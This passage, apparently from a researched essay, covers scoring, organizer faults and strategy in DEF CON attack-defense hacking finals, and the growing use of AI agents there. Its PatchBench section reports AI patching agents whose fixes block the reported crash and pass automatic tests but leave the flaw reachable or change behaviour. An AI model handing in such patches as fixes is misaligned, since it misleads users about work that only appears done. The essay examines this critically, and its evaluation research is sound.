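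The 2020 stealth port also has a simple reading in terms of the model. The port let an attacker set $q$ to zero in exchange for half of $u$, and when $q$ is zero, the best strategy in the model's second example is to attack from the moment of discovery. Two of the paper's writers helped run that year's game. Shoshitaishvili was a founder of the Order, and Bao hosted the contest with the group from 2018, according to the biography printed with her *How Shall We Play a Game?* The Order didn't mention the model when it explained the port.

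Other assumptions fit badly. The model treats knowing a flaw as having an exploit, a simplification that Bao and colleagues acknowledge. This rules out Samurai's position on reeducation, where the team could patch a flaw it couldn't yet exploit. The model also assumes each player has unlimited staff, so working on an exploit never delays a patch. It considers one flaw at a time, while a service built in stages may have many. It has only two players, so it omits both the bystanders, who provided most of the flags in the race above, and A's 420 lost flags.

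Bao and colleagues tested their method on the Cyber Grand Challenge. Shellphish, which came third, had attacked and patched right away, so its results gave a fair picture of its skills. The researchers estimated those skills from the first 15 of 95 rounds, then used the model to choose Shellphish's moves for the rest of the game while keeping every other team's play unchanged. Shellphish's total rose from 254,452 to 268,543, which would have passed the actual runner-up's 262,036 and won another $250,000 in prize money. A second test, on 11 programs in the last 15 or so rounds, raised the score from 38,599 to 40,733.

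The improved Shellphish's gain is limited evidence for clever timing. The contest wasn't zero-sum, so Bao and colleagues solved each round separately, without the planning across rounds that the model was meant to capture. They report that the improved Shellphish withdrew some patches after detecting how much they reduced availability. Since Fuzyll's idle system would have outscored the real Shellphish, much of the gain may have come simply from patching less. The other teams also couldn't respond, whereas in a real game they might have attacked the programs that Shellphish had stopped protecting.

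### Scripts, nights and numbers

The race table assumes that A steals flags from every other team in every tick, which takes a reliable exploit launcher. The Maltese Citizens wrote their own, and an open-source one called ataka does a similar job. In a sixteen-team game, a team whose launcher breaks for one tick misses 15 flags per service. Samurai's failure in the first minute ruined a plan that had taken all night.

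Launchers depend on details that the organizers can change. In 2025 they assigned each team's services random network ports instead of the fixed ones used in earlier years, and teams had to repair their tools on the first morning, according to The Overseers Collective's *DEF CON Capture the Flag Organizers Proposal, 2025* (2025). The Overseers, a group of players who bid to run the contest after the Nautilus Institute, proposed that teams upload their exploits and let the organizers run them all on equal machines. Legitimate Business Syndicate did much the same in 2016.

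Overnight work decides races because teams still have the service files after the network closes, so a team that sleeps can face finished exploits when play resumes. In 2021 the Order released ooows-p92021 on Friday evening, and the next thing it announced after reopening on Saturday was the first theft from that service. It released hyper-o on Saturday night after play had stopped, and StarBugs exploited it soon after play began on Sunday. Samurai's two late nights in 2018 also began with services released at or near closing time.

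Having more people helps with all of this, and it also lets a team work in shifts at night. The third-placed team of 2023, TWN48, had 54 members, 35 of them students and 19 professionals, according to e-Discovery Team's *Defcon Chronicles* (2023). Maltese Citizens, with thirty or more members, came eighth in 2025. Two teams are too few to show how much size matters. The number of chairs in the hall doesn't limit a team's size, since in 2021 each team had eight chairs and could have as many people online as it liked.

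### The case against the current format

The Overseers think team size now matters most. They describe a finalist as a set of sub-teams that barely speak to each other, each working on its own service, and say that more people means more points. They say organizers add services to keep the game hard, which requires still more people, and small teams merge to keep up. The bid's leader, SuperFashi, helped create Blue Water in 2022 by merging Water Paddler with perfect blue.

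The Overseers reject a cap on team size as artificial and hard to enforce, and the oversized rosters of 2004 support their view. They propose giving each team one marker on a shared map instead. A team could download a service, read its traffic, or submit patches and exploits only while its marker was nearby, so the whole team would have to agree on where to go. Exploits already uploaded would keep running. The Overseers admit that a large team could still solve more challenges, but expect it to lose points through poor coordination.

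They answer the objection that this would slow the fighting down by saying that teams make major changes to exploits and patches at most once every 20 to 30 minutes, or every four to six five-minute ticks. If that is right, the small $d$ in the race above is a little optimistic for most rivals. The map would also change the best time to use an exploit. A rival too far away to read the traffic can't start copying the exploit, so a team would do best to use it just after the strongest teams had moved away.

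Their second complaint is that nobody knows when a service will close. Two equally good teams may choose different services, one of which closes after eight hours while the other runs for another day. The organizers can also change the closing time during the game, depending on how they think play is going. The Order of the Overflow had partly dealt with this in 2021 by committing to flag limits in advance. But after the leak on the first morning, it told captains that the limits would probably not apply. It later confirmed the limit of 600 for ooows-p92021, and said it would replace the first version of hyper-o at 100, 200, 300 or 400 flags, depending on how heavily teams were exploiting it.

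On the Overseers' map, services would close on a schedule as the edge moved inward. This would be fairer to teams deciding where to assign people, but it would also make it easier to hold back exploits, since a team can only save one for a service's last few ticks if it knows when they are. Uncertainty about closing times pushes teams to use exploits early, which is probably better for the game.

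The third complaint is about what the Overseers call "CTF homework". When services stay live overnight, players must choose between exhaustion and falling behind, for what amounts to 52 hours. In 2020 the Order of the Overflow split the online finals into four eight-hour shifts with nine hours between them, to reduce the risk of anyone "collapsing and nearly dying (again) from hacking too hard". Players could still choose not to sleep during the breaks.

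The Overseers proposed starting each day with a new map and new services, so that teams would have nothing left to work on at night. This is the most convincing of their proposals, but it would rule out services that unfold over more than a day, like the jukebox of 2025. DEF CON chose the Benevolent Bureau of Birds instead, and a merged team won the Bureau's first final.

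## How a final breaks down and how the fault shows

Captains who time their attacks to the tick rely on the organizers to plant current flags, count points correctly and keep the servers running. In several finals the organizers failed at one of these for hours or days. Most of the documented cases come from finals run by the Order of the Overflow, which told captains about its mistakes at meetings before and after each period of play and later published its notes. Other organizers wrote less about their mistakes, so the Order's finals probably look more accident-prone than they were.

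### Flags that earned nothing

On the last day of the 2018 finals, the captain of DEFKOR00T told the organizers that the team had been exploiting the service reeducation for about 45 minutes and had received only zeroes. According to the Order of the Overflow, the organizers hurriedly fixed the service, and DEFKOR00T then became the first team to steal a real flag from it. The organizers didn't compensate the team for the lost time.

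With five-minute ticks and all 23 opponents vulnerable, DEFKOR00T missed about 207 flags. It already led the attack category, so those flags would have lowered every other team's score there without raising its own. PPP's attack score would have dropped from 314 to about 290, and DEFKOR00T would have won by about 50 points instead of 26.

Only a team with a working exploit could have noticed this fault. Samurai, for example, could not have, because it was still writing its exploit for reeducation when time ran out. An ordinary availability check would also have missed it, because a service works the same whatever string is in its flag file.

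For 2019 the Order added a program to look for stale flags (flags left over from an earlier tick), and its members remember no such trouble that year. In 2020 they believed the program was watching every service, but it wasn't.

Just before the fourth and last shift, the developer of the affected service, bdooos, merged in the newest version of the Order's service template. The merge mistakenly switched a setting from "shared" to "private". This setting apparently decides whether all opponents reach one copy of a service or each gets its own. The program that planted flags then put them in the wrong copies. The person who applied the change didn't notice, and nobody retested the flags because they had worked the day before.

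The first warning came several hours into the shift, when PPP sent in a ticket (a written question to the organizers) about old flags. bdooos also published the flags of teams that failed its availability check and left them on display, so the organizers thought PPP was describing that and missed its remark that the flags had "recently showed up". About an hour later A\*0\*E asked something similar and got the same explanation. Eleven minutes after that, A\*0\*E wrote that it was exploiting the service but getting no valid flags, and the organizers looked at the machines.

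The organizers handled another case better. Organizer Adam Doupe's notes from the 2020 captains' meetings (adamdoupe, 2020) list occasional stale flags on sloootmachine soon after its release. The organizers stopped the whole game for ten minutes and fixed them, so no team lost scoring time to its rivals.

The 2021 finals had a milder version of this problem. Some services ran on separate servers, and after a restart they briefly held a placeholder until the organizers' program wrote the real flag. Zardus's log includes a warning to teams about this. An attacker whose script detected the placeholder only had to try again.

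### Scores that were wrong

For the first two days of the 2018 finals, the Order's program undercounted defense points. PPP noticed. The organizers corrected the program, ran it again on the recorded events, and showed captains the faulty code. The Order of the Overflow's *day2 scores* lists every team before and after the correction. The top six places stayed the same, but all eighteen teams below them moved. Seven of them moved by four places or more:

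| Team (2018, after two days) | Defense points, before and after | Place, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| koreanbadass | 63 → 120 | 14th → 7th |
| Samurai | 88 → 121 | 8th → 14th |
| Shellphish | 93 → 94 | 18th → 24th |
| RPISEC | 88 → 151 | 15th → 10th |
| hxp | 93 → 137 | 7th → 11th |
| r3kapig | 71 → 130 | 23rd → 19th |
| KaisHack+PLUS+GoN | 85 → 92 | 19th → 23rd |

The scoreboard showed Shellphish tied for the fourth-best defense of 24 teams, when its true count was the second-lowest. A captain relying on it had no reason to move people to patching. The organizers could correct the total but could not undo any decisions teams had made because of it.

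In 2013 Legitimate Business Syndicate's network settings wrongly throttled connections to the server where teams handed in stolen tokens, so some tokens expired before teams could redeem them. The group credited these tokens from its logs after the game, because the fault had hurt some teams more than others. It did not correct the error that had left it holding undivided points, arguing that this had affected all teams equally and that they had played the game "as implemented".

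The claim that the error affected all teams equally is doubtful, because it hurt teams that relied on popular exploits more. The other argument is stronger, because teams had chosen their attacks under the rule as it actually worked, and changing the rule afterwards would have changed the value of those choices.

The Order faced a similar choice in 2020. In the King of the Hill game pinboooll, a bug reset a team's score when it earned an achievement, and the organizers recalculated the results. They did not recalculate defense points for rorschach, whose copies crashed because they had too little memory. adamdoupe points out that a crashed copy could not leak a flag. But the Order's formula could reward downtime, so some owners of crashed copies may have earned defense points. To take those points back, the organizers would have had to guess which copies would have lost flags if they had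 kept running.

A scoring program can also run exactly as written and still produce a false score. In doublethink, a King of the Hill task from 2018, each team wrote one small file that had to print a flag on as many kinds of computer as possible. PPP's file worked on 8. According to Hume, two other teams scored 9 and 11 by running several submissions at once, so that one could fake another's output.

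If both fakes ranked above PPP's eight, PPP got 3 points a tick instead of 10. Judging by the final scores from the Order of the Overflow, 25 such ticks would have been enough for PPP to lose the title. Hume doesn't say how long the fakes lasted or which teams made them. The Order may have considered them fair play, since another of its King of the Hill tasks that year had a flaw that let teams award themselves any score.

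### Rulings and announcements

In the 2020 game, the Order blocked Tea Deliverers for six minutes over a suspicious patch. The patch was legal, and the team had compressed it, not obfuscated it. The team also lost the patch, because its captain agreed to remove it to get back in. The Order had blocked teams before for sending too many requests per second. A flood of requests does need to be stopped at once, but organizers can ask a captain about a suspicious patch before blocking the team, as the Order promised to do in future.

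The Order's habit of giving short answers made such misunderstandings more likely. Players call it "fuzzing the organizers" when a team asks question after question, hoping a reply will give something away. The practice favors teams that share a language with the organizers, mostly English, so the Order answered as little as it could. Several teams suggested making all tickets public during the game, which the organizers had also considered. Every team would then see the same answers, but a question can reveal what the team asking it has found.

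The 2020 scoreboard also gave the wrong location for the flag in bdooos. A\*0\*E asked about it at 11:44 on the last morning, and four minutes later the organizers posted a correction on the page where teams managed their services. They had promised to copy every announcement to Discord and Twitter, but they did this by hand, and somebody forgot this one. PPP missed the correction. At the time, the organizers were fifteen minutes away from a public broadcast that two of them were leaving the game to present.

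In 2018 the team Samurai forged a challenge announcement. It broke into rivals' copies of the web service bew and added a script to the pages. When a player looked away from the page, the script replaced it with a copy of the official scoreboard that listed a fake challenge. One team downloaded the fake program, apparently without running it. Several teams asked the organizers why the challenge wasn't on the projector screens, and one organizer asked another whether they had released it by accident. The organizers later told Samurai that they loved the idea.

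In 2021 the organizers accidentally sent some teams a file containing many unreleased services. They couldn't take it back, so they gave it to everybody and warned that some of the services might change or never appear.

### Overload and interference

The organizers bring a small rack of computers to Las Vegas, and one demanding service can overload it. In 2018 a service needed far more processing power under attack than the Order expected, and the infrastructure failed. One team complained bitterly in public. The Order says this team wasn't the first to write an exploit for the service and almost certainly wasn't the worst affected.

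In 2019 the Order of the Overflow strictly limited how fast teams could open connections. That protects the servers but handicaps exploits that need many attempts. The 2020 game was online, so the organizers could rent more machines. According to the Order, they also ran a separate copy of many services for each pair of teams, or 256 copies of each service for sixteen teams. If team A crashed its copy of team B's service, team C could still attack B through its own copy.

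Separate copies also make a lockout like the one in bew much less useful, because an intruder can lock out only itself.

The drawback is that the organizers have to plant 256 flags per service in every tick and check that each one arrived. Other teams also can't see a fault in a single copy. In 2021 a broken copy of ooows-broadcooom delayed PPP in the race to exploit the service first, which Katzebin won. Some services can't use separate copies because teams have to interact inside them.

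Organizers also rely on rules to prevent disruption. In 2018 the Order of the Overflow threatened to expel, without warning, any team that overloaded a service or unplugged another team's cable, even by accident. By 2020 it tolerated crashes that teams caused while testing exploits. The rules are hard to enforce because organizers have to work out who sent the traffic. Near the end of the 2020 game, somebody flooded the bdooos service. The organizers thought they knew which team was responsible and threatened to disqualify it retroactively if it didn't come forward.

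### The two points of 2020

A\*0\*E won the 2020 finals with 970 points to PPP's 968. Both scores are given as whole numbers, so the unrounded gap was between one and three points.

Two points is not much, judging by the Order of the Overflow's scoreboard for 2019, when sixteen teams also played. The best attacker that year had 1,442 flags and the best defender had 213 defense points. If the leaders of 2020 had similar counts, a flag was worth about 0.24 points and a defense point about 1.6. Two points would then be about eight flags, roughly half of what one good exploit takes from fifteen opponents in a single tick.

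Each of that year's faults could have shifted the scores by more than that, and not all in the same direction. According to adamdoupe's notes, A\*0\*E lost several rounds of scoring to stale flags on bdooos, so it might have won by a larger margin without them. PPP missed the correction about the flag's location, and answers that the service was "running as intended" misled the team.

Even the Tea Deliverers ruling could have mattered, although the team finished 91 points behind third place and 115 ahead of fifth. While it was out of the game, it couldn't steal flags from A\*0\*E or PPP. One theft could have changed either team's defense count by a point, most of the margin between them.

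The Order argues that nobody can calculate what the result would have been without a particular fault, because the game would have changed for everyone. This is convincing for faults that stopped things from happening. Had A\*0\*E received valid flags, its victims would have seen losses on the scoreboard and might have patched. Other teams might have copied the exploit, and captains might have taken people off other services, but the logs can't show what teams would have done.

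The 2018 scoring error was different because every theft had been recorded correctly and only the addition was wrong. In a case between these two, an auditor could still estimate the direct loss if the database kept the stale flags that teams tried to submit. Counting them would give a rough minimum for what each team lost, but it wouldn't show who should have won.

### Checks for running or auditing a game

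These cases suggest a few precautions, most of which organizers have tried.

1. Test flags end to end. In every tick, read the flag from each copy of each service the way an intruder would, submit it under a test account, and confirm that the server accepts it. Repeat this after every change to a service and at the start of each day. Plant an expired flag on purpose now and then, to make sure that the alarm is running.
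2. Keep a log that can be replayed. Besides recording thefts separately from points, the Legitimate Business Syndicate almost never overwrote anything in its database. It also practiced restoring backups, which let it try out score corrections on a copy during the game. The Order needed that practice in 2021, when a slow database restore delayed the last morning's start by half an hour.
3. Publish the data and the formula while the game is running. The Order of the Overflow's *What data is canonical?* tells players which file to calculate from and asks them to report any mismatch. The formula there treats the best count in each category as at least 100, so a team that steals the first flag of the game gets 3.5 points and not 350. Outsiders do check, as the Roptimus audit of 2013 showed.
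4. Publish the code too, if possible. The Order released its game system in February 2022, after its last final, according to Ecosyste.ms' *dcf-game-infrastructure-public*. The Overseers Collective's *DEF CON CTF Proposal* promised to do so at least a month before the contest, when players could still find the bugs.
5. Record every intervention, with the time, the reason and the teams affected. When the Order adjusted PPP's score in 2021, it accidentally credited some attacks to its own test team. It announced the mistake and removed those attacks. An auditor who had only the final totals couldn't have told a correction like that from a theft.

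## What AI systems have done in attack-defense play

Even a complete log of a final records only which team stole a flag or installed a patch, not whether a person or an AI system found the flaw. The 2016 finals are an exception because one of the teams was a program.

### Mayhem against the human teams

Mayhem, a program that had just won the all-machine Cyber Grand Challenge, received a place in the human finals as its prize. It finished last of fifteen teams.

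Every human team beat Mayhem in the 2016 finals. The platform doesn't explain why, since Mayhem had already competed on it and the human teams had to learn it. Legitimate Business Syndicate had planned since 2015 to run those finals on the machine contest's architecture. According to Jamf's *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*, the machines had played on a purpose-built operating system with less variability than an ordinary one.

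The difficulty of the services may have held Mayhem back, since the organizers of a final write them to keep the best human reverse engineers busy for three days. Patching may also have hurt it, as it seems to have hurt several finalists in the machine contest. Mayhem's placing alone doesn't show the cause.

Mayhem predates today's language models and looked for flaws through automated testing and mathematical analysis of a program's code, so its last-place finish is a poor guide to what current agents can do.

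### An agent in the 2025 finals

An agent is a program that lets a language model plan its own steps, use tools and try again when something fails. Blue Water used one to win the LiveCTF bracket in 2025. SRLabs' player reports that the Blue Water competitor started the agent at the beginning of each match and then also worked on the puzzle by hand. In one match, the competitor kept working on a puzzle after the agent had submitted its flag.

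The agent solved three of the five puzzles on its own. In the other two matches the human may just have been quicker, so the agent could probably solve at least three in five puzzles like these.

Blue Water has published little about its setup. After watching the recordings again, SRLabs' player thought the agent was based on Devin, a commercial AI software engineer, with about ten copies running side by side. Running several copies helps in a speed match because only the fastest has to succeed. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes a more elaborate arrangement, where a coordinating model passes useful discoveries between agents and prompts any agent that gets stuck. Some players felt Blue Water's approach bordered on cheating, but no rule forbade it.

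LiveCTF is the part of the finals most like the qualifier, because players have no service to keep running and no opponent changes the target halfway through.

Language models did much less in the rest of the contest. According to Include Security, teams solved two challenges at the 2025 finals with major help from a language model, and the models were of little use for the others. One of the two was probably ico, an attack-defense service that a language model reportedly solved almost by itself.

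The other services may have been too large and too strange for the models of the time. SRLabs' player mentions a single three-megabyte compiled Rust program, stripped of its function names, that contained more than ten challenges. The player doesn't mention any help from AI in a long account of the jukebox service. In April 2026, Include Security already called August 2025 "a long time ago" by the standards of this field.

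### AI enters the rules

According to Lee, in 2026 the Benevolent Bureau of Birds restricted AI-only solving in the May qualifier and marked teams down for it, then allowed unlimited AI use in the finals. Blue Water had already used AI in the finals before the rules explicitly allowed it.

Teams in the qualifier declared how they would use AI. According to CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026), the Brazilian team pwn de queijo declared "HumanLedAi", which allowed AI help as long as people led the work. The team had roughly 73 participants and came 28th of 686.

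The team's experience shows how hard it is to separate the two kinds of work. One puzzle, night-owl, was a radio recording that seemed to come from a classroom quiz system. An agent reported that the tones fit a grid of 32 steps, and the players believed this for a while, but the grid was actually much finer. When the decoded symbols made no sense and the players had run out of good guesses, they handed the search to agents, which tried sorting the tones by timing, by device and by several alphabets. None of these worked, and the team didn't solve the puzzle until after the contest.

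In another puzzle, the players had to recover eight missing characters from photographs of printed network traffic. One player noticed that the packet's checksum, a short number calculated from all its bytes, limited what the missing characters could be. To use it, the team needed the exact second the server sent the packet, which two players had already got wrong. A third player asked an agent to work it out from other timestamps, and its answer led to the flag.

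A human had the key idea there and the agent did a necessary step, which seems to be what the Birds meant by human-led. But a team that let an agent do everything could have made the same declaration, and its flag would have looked the same.

### The 2026 finals

The Birds may also have dropped the LiveCTF bracket, in which Blue Water's agent had done well, from the finals. Seoul Shinmun's *SK Shieldus EQST Proves Its Global AI Security Ability* (2026) describes the 2026 finals as attack-defense combined with King of the Hill, and CloudLabs UFSCar lists LiveCTF among the formats in the qualifier. If the bracket moved to the qualifier, AI could help a finalist only through the services and the King of the Hill tasks.

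Blue Water won, but it would have been a favorite even without its agents. Kevin Stevens, a PhD student on the team, told Georgia Tech that he had finished second three years in a row, and the champions of those years were now running the contest. Georgia Tech's account of the victory doesn't mention AI, and the only contribution it describes in detail is Stevens's rebate service.

At least one other finalist had outside help with AI. Before the contest, Kim Mi-jung (2026) reported in ZDNet Korea that the Korean company Wrtn Technologies would support the team Cold Fusion with AI for analyzing vulnerabilities. Teams with Korean players finished second to fifth, seventh, ninth and twelfth (Kim Ki-chan, 2026, also in ZDNet Korea). Other teams came second and third, so Cold Fusion finished fourth at best. It is not known how much the sponsor's support helped.

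No published figures separate AI work from human work in the 2026 finals, and neither Georgia Tech nor the Korean reports give results by service. That leaves opinion, such as Kim Ki-chan's column *What the "Hacking Olympics" DEF CON 2026 Showed* (2026), which has a subheading to the effect that a team's strength now lies in how well it handles AI.

Park Se-jun, a founder of the security company Theori, has played in fifteen finals and won nine. In May, in Weekly Kyunghyang's *Hacking Is Possible Without Expert Knowledge*, he announced that he was retiring from the contest because it was no longer fun. He said that winning now depends on who uses AI to solve problems fastest, and that people write fewer attacks and patches themselves.

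Few people know the game better, but he spoke before the 2026 finals and about hacking contests in general. Theori also sells Xint, an AI system that finds vulnerabilities. Theori's team was one of the three that became the Birds, so the new organizers presumably knew his view when they decided to let finalists use AI freely.

Park also said that AI lets attackers turn a published patch into a working attack within minutes. He was talking about companies, but the point also matters in any final where teams can download each other's patches, as they could in 2025. A rival could attack every unpatched team one tick after the first patch went live. In the formal model by Bao and colleagues, this would cut the delay between a patch and the exploit built from it to one round, and give a team that finds a flaw a strong reason to attack before it patches.

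In 2026, DEF CON's AI Village also held a contest for agents alone, separate from the finals. About 200 teams built agents on a supplied model, and the agents chose their own attacks. SK Shieldus' hacking group came fifth and also played in the finals as part of an alliance. The agents' task was to collect flags, as in question-and-answer contests. AI-assisted teams are faster in those contests, although the best human team still solved more challenges in the comparison reported in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026).

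### The same model on both sides

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested whether AI is better at attacking or defending. They ran agents without human players in 23 matches on Battlegrounds, an attack-defense game run by the training company Hack The Box.

Two teams played each match, and each received an identical vulnerable Linux machine. Each team ran two agents at once, a red one to attack and a blue one to defend. The blue agent had the administrator's password for its own team's machine, while the red agent had only the network address of the opponent's. All four agents ran on the May 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4. Nobody helped them once a match began.

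A match lasted 15 minutes, as long as three ticks of a DEF CON final. A team earned 100 points for a flag that an ordinary user could read and another 200 for one that needed full control of the machine. It could earn up to 200 more for keeping its own machine available, awarded at two moments in the match according to how many availability checks the machine had passed so far.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the red agent got into the opponent's machine at all. They measured defense in three increasingly strict ways. The loosest required the blue agent to fix at least one flaw. "Operational defense" also required the machine to stay fully available for the whole match. "Complete defense" required all of this and that the opponent never got in.

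The 23 matches had 46 teams. The team counts below are calculated from the published percentages, except for the last row, which comes from the match descriptions.

| Result | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red agent got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Blue agent fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Blue agent fixed a flaw with full availability | 11 | 23.9% |
| The same, and the opponent never got in | 7 | 15.2% |
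| Red agent captured a flag | apparently 4 | 8.7% |

On the loosest measure, defense was almost twice as successful as attack (p = 0.0193). A gap at least this large would appear by chance in about one in fifty experiments if the agents were equally good at both. When the machine also had to stay available, defense was slightly less successful than attack, and on the strictest measure it was about half as successful. Neither of these two differences was statistically significant.

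More than half of the teams that fixed a flaw therefore failed to keep full availability. The patch wasn't always the cause, since some blue agents broke something else, such as the remote login settings. A team that broke its machine failed even if it later repaired it.

A few failures may not have been the agents' fault. In one match, on a machine called Darron, both teams lost 25 availability points, although only one had patched anything. The equal loss looks like a fault in the game, the kind that Legitimate Business Syndicate's private copies were meant to catch. If the researchers applied their definition strictly, the team that patched Darron still counted as failing at operational defense.

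### What 23 matches can show

The sample is too small to support the claim that attack and defense are equally successful. With 13 successful attacks, the test Balassone and colleagues used would have given "no significant difference" for any number of successful defenses from 5 to 23, or from less than half as many as the attacks to nearly twice as many.

The one significant result also narrowly fails a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The study compared attack with three versions of defense, so the correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0167, and the p-value was 0.0193.

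Balassone and colleagues argue that their test is conservative because it treats each team's attack and defense as unrelated, and a paired test would be more sensitive. That is reasonable, but the two teams in a match also shared the same type of machine. In five of the first seven matches, either both red agents got in or neither did. The study therefore has less independent evidence than 46 unrelated teams would provide, perhaps closer to that of 23 teams.

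The paper also treats attack and defense unequally, tightening the definition of defense twice but keeping the loosest definition of attack throughout. A DEF CON team that breaks into a rival's service but doesn't capture the flag earns nothing. If attack means capturing a flag, only about four teams succeeded, compared with eleven operational and seven complete defenses. These differences are also too small to be significant, but they favor defense rather than attack.

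Twelve of the 23 matches were draws. The most common score was 200 to 200, with neither team capturing a flag and both machines fully available. Only three of the eleven wins came from captured flags. In the other eight, the winner lost fewer availability points than its opponent.

Two of the first seven matches show how this happened. On a machine called Ashlee, one team broke in, captured a flag and patched its own machine, but lost 100 availability points. Its opponent broke in but didn't capture a flag, and it didn't find or fix any flaws on its own machine. The match ended in a draw. On another machine, Jaeden, both teams broke in and patched their own machines, but neither captured a flag, and the team with less downtime won 143 to 85.

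Across these seven matches, teams that patched something averaged about 144 of the 200 availability points, and teams that patched nothing averaged about 179. Only one of the fourteen scores was above 200. A team that did nothing, and whose machine stayed up, would have lost to that one opponent and tied or beaten the rest. Fuzyll calculated the same result for the 2016 machine contest, which used entirely different technology.

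The winning score of 350 came on a machine called Jayne. The team took full control of its opponent's machine and collected 300 points for flags. This was the only time in the study that any team took full control. The opponent had found a flaw in its own machine but hadn't fixed it. The agents could win by attacking, but they rarely got that far in 15 minutes.

### How far this is from a final

The game differs from a DEF CON final in most of the ways earlier organizers argued about. Each flag counts once, so a team earns nothing more if its exploit works again five minutes later. Teams get no traffic captures to replay and no rivals' patches to copy. With only two teams, there is no slow team from which all the others can take easy flags.

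The agents in the study also did different work from DEF CON finalists, who study an unfamiliar compiled program for hours or days and then attack it on other machines. The agents scanned ordinary Linux machines for known kinds of weakness and had 15 minutes to find one. The blue agent also had complete control of its machine, which DEF CON teams no longer have.

Longer matches might have favored either side. An agent that needed 20 minutes to break in counted as a failure in this study, but in a final it would have hours left to use its exploit. A blue agent would also have had time to notice a failed check and repair its patch, so a working patch would have been in place for most of the match.

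Balassone and colleagues ran every agent on the same model and didn't compare the agents with people or with other models. They didn't vary the order in which the agents started, and they drew the machines at random from the game's pool without matching them for difficulty. Three of the 23 matches used a machine type that had already appeared.

Two of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, which makes the framework that ran the agents, and the paper's summary ends with a call for defenders to adopt such frameworks. The affiliation doesn't affect the counts, but the evidence for that advice is a result in which most of the patched machines lost availability.

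AI has also defended for longer against human attackers, in the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams keep a network running while professionals try to break in. The teams don't attack each other, so the contest tests only defense. In March 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in the western regional round, which lasted 16 hours, as long as that year's DEF CON finals. Claude came sixth of nine against student teams that had qualified.

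An all-Claude team defended in the regional finals a year later, according to *When the Swarm Met the Swarm* (qweary, 2026). The writer, one of the attackers, also used a swarm of AI agents, so AI systems were on both sides for part of the contest, as in the 15-minute study.

### Patches that only look right

A patch can also fail in ways that no availability check would detect. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 patching agents on 213 flaws in 32 real software projects. Three were the top systems from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, and the other eight were general coding agents, such as Codex and Claude Code, with various models.

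Earlier tests mostly checked only whether the input that had crashed the original program, called a proof of concept, still crashed the patched one. Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol passed this check on 97.3 percent of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench, an older benchmark, on a budget of at most five dollars a task.

Shen and colleagues suspected that much of this success was misleading. On average, a quarter of the agents' patches were very similar to those human developers had written for the same flaws, so the models may have been repeating fixes from their training data. Remembered fixes should help little in a final, where the organizers write new services every year, so scores on well-known flaws probably overstate how well the agents would do there.

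The agents also tended to repair the place where the program crashed, even when the mistake was elsewhere. One case involved mruby, a program that runs Ruby code. Its compiler is supposed to pack a function call's arguments into a single list when there are 15 or more, but in one kind of call it miscounted and didn't pack them. A later part of the program then treated an ordinary value as the address of a list and read memory it shouldn't have.

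The developers corrected the count. The agent instead added a check at the point of the crash that the value was a list. This stopped the reported crash, but a similar call elsewhere still read the wrong memory. If the first argument happened to be a real list, the program returned a wrong answer without an error.

In a final, this patch would stop a rival who replayed the original exploit, but a rival who understood the flaw could still reach it through the other call. The availability check might or might not catch the wrong answer.

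For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose correct fix lies outside the functions active when the program crashes. They moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and altered the surrounding code so that agents could not simply repeat a known fix. They tested each patch with many crashing inputs. They also ran ordinary inputs and the project's own tests, and compared the results with those of a correctly repaired copy.

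These tests correspond fairly well to what happens to a patch in a final:

| Test of the patch | Closest event in a final | Best three agents |
|---|---|---|
| The original crashing input no longer works | A rival replays a captured exploit | above 97% pass |
| Related crashing inputs no longer work either | Rivals vary the exploit | 75–82% pass |
| Ordinary inputs also give the right results | The organizers check the service | about half pass |

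Averaged over all 11 agents, the success rate using the first test alone was 1.83 times the rate using all three. At that ratio, an agent that passed all three tests on 50 tasks would appear to have solved about 92 if only the first test were used.

The figures from the 15-minute matches were similar. Of the 25 teams that fixed a flaw, 11 (44 percent) kept full availability. The two studies measured different things, and PatchBench deliberately used hard flaws, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, agents more than a year newer had the same weakness of stopping an attack without preserving the program's behavior.

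A finalist's agent could do better or worse than half. The availability check in a final tests only some of a service's functions, while PatchBench compares the program's results closely with those of the correct repair, so some patches that failed PatchBench would pass in a final. Shen and colleagues also cite an audit of AI Cyber Challenge entries, in which 16 to 38 percent of the patches by Claude Code and the contestant Team Atlanta passed every automatic test but were still wrong.

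The agents in PatchBench had the source code and an input that triggered the flaw. DEF CON teams usually start with neither, and at some finals they could change only a few bytes of the program.

Bigger budgets didn't help the agents much, since their results leveled off well before they had used five times the normal amount. On 67 of the 213 tasks, all 11 agents failed. A team that ran every agent on every flaw, and could always pick out a correct patch when there was one, would still have left almost a third of the flaws unpatched.

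## Using the format to rank AI attack agents

The designers of the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, an all-machine contest, tested its scoring rules on four imaginary entrants: one that only attacked, one that only defended, one that did both and one that did nothing. According to *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), the entrant that only attacked would have scored 0 out of 4 on each program in the qualifier, no better than the idle one. Under the rules for the final, it would have scored 4 against an idle opponent, as much as the entrant that did both. Anyone ranking AI attack agents should start with the same exercise, because the choice of scoring rules can determine which agent wins.

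### A game to score by hand

Four agents play one service for 20 ticks.

- A finds the flaw on its own and attacks every opponent from tick 3. It never patches.
- B can only replay. It copies A's attack from its own recorded traffic and uses it from tick 5.
- C has a correct patch running from tick 4 and never attacks.
- D submits a patch that blocks everyone, ordinary users as well as attackers.

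B's lag of two ticks is realistic. In 2013 Legitimate Business Syndicate released recordings ten minutes late, or two five-minute ticks.

The starting point is a set of rules like the Order of the Overflow's, without King of the Hill. The organizers test every patch before accepting it, so they reject D's patch and D's original copy stays up. Victims can read their own traffic. Attack and defense are worth 50 points each, scaled to the best agent.

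A steals three flags in tick 3. C is safe after that, so A steals one flag each from B and D in each of the remaining 17 ticks, for a total of 37. B steals one flag each from A and D in every tick from 5 to 20, for a total of 32. A earns defense points only in ticks 3 and 4, before B starts stealing its flags. C earns 17 defense points, one for each tick from 4 to 20. B and D earn none because they lose flags in every tick from tick 3 on.

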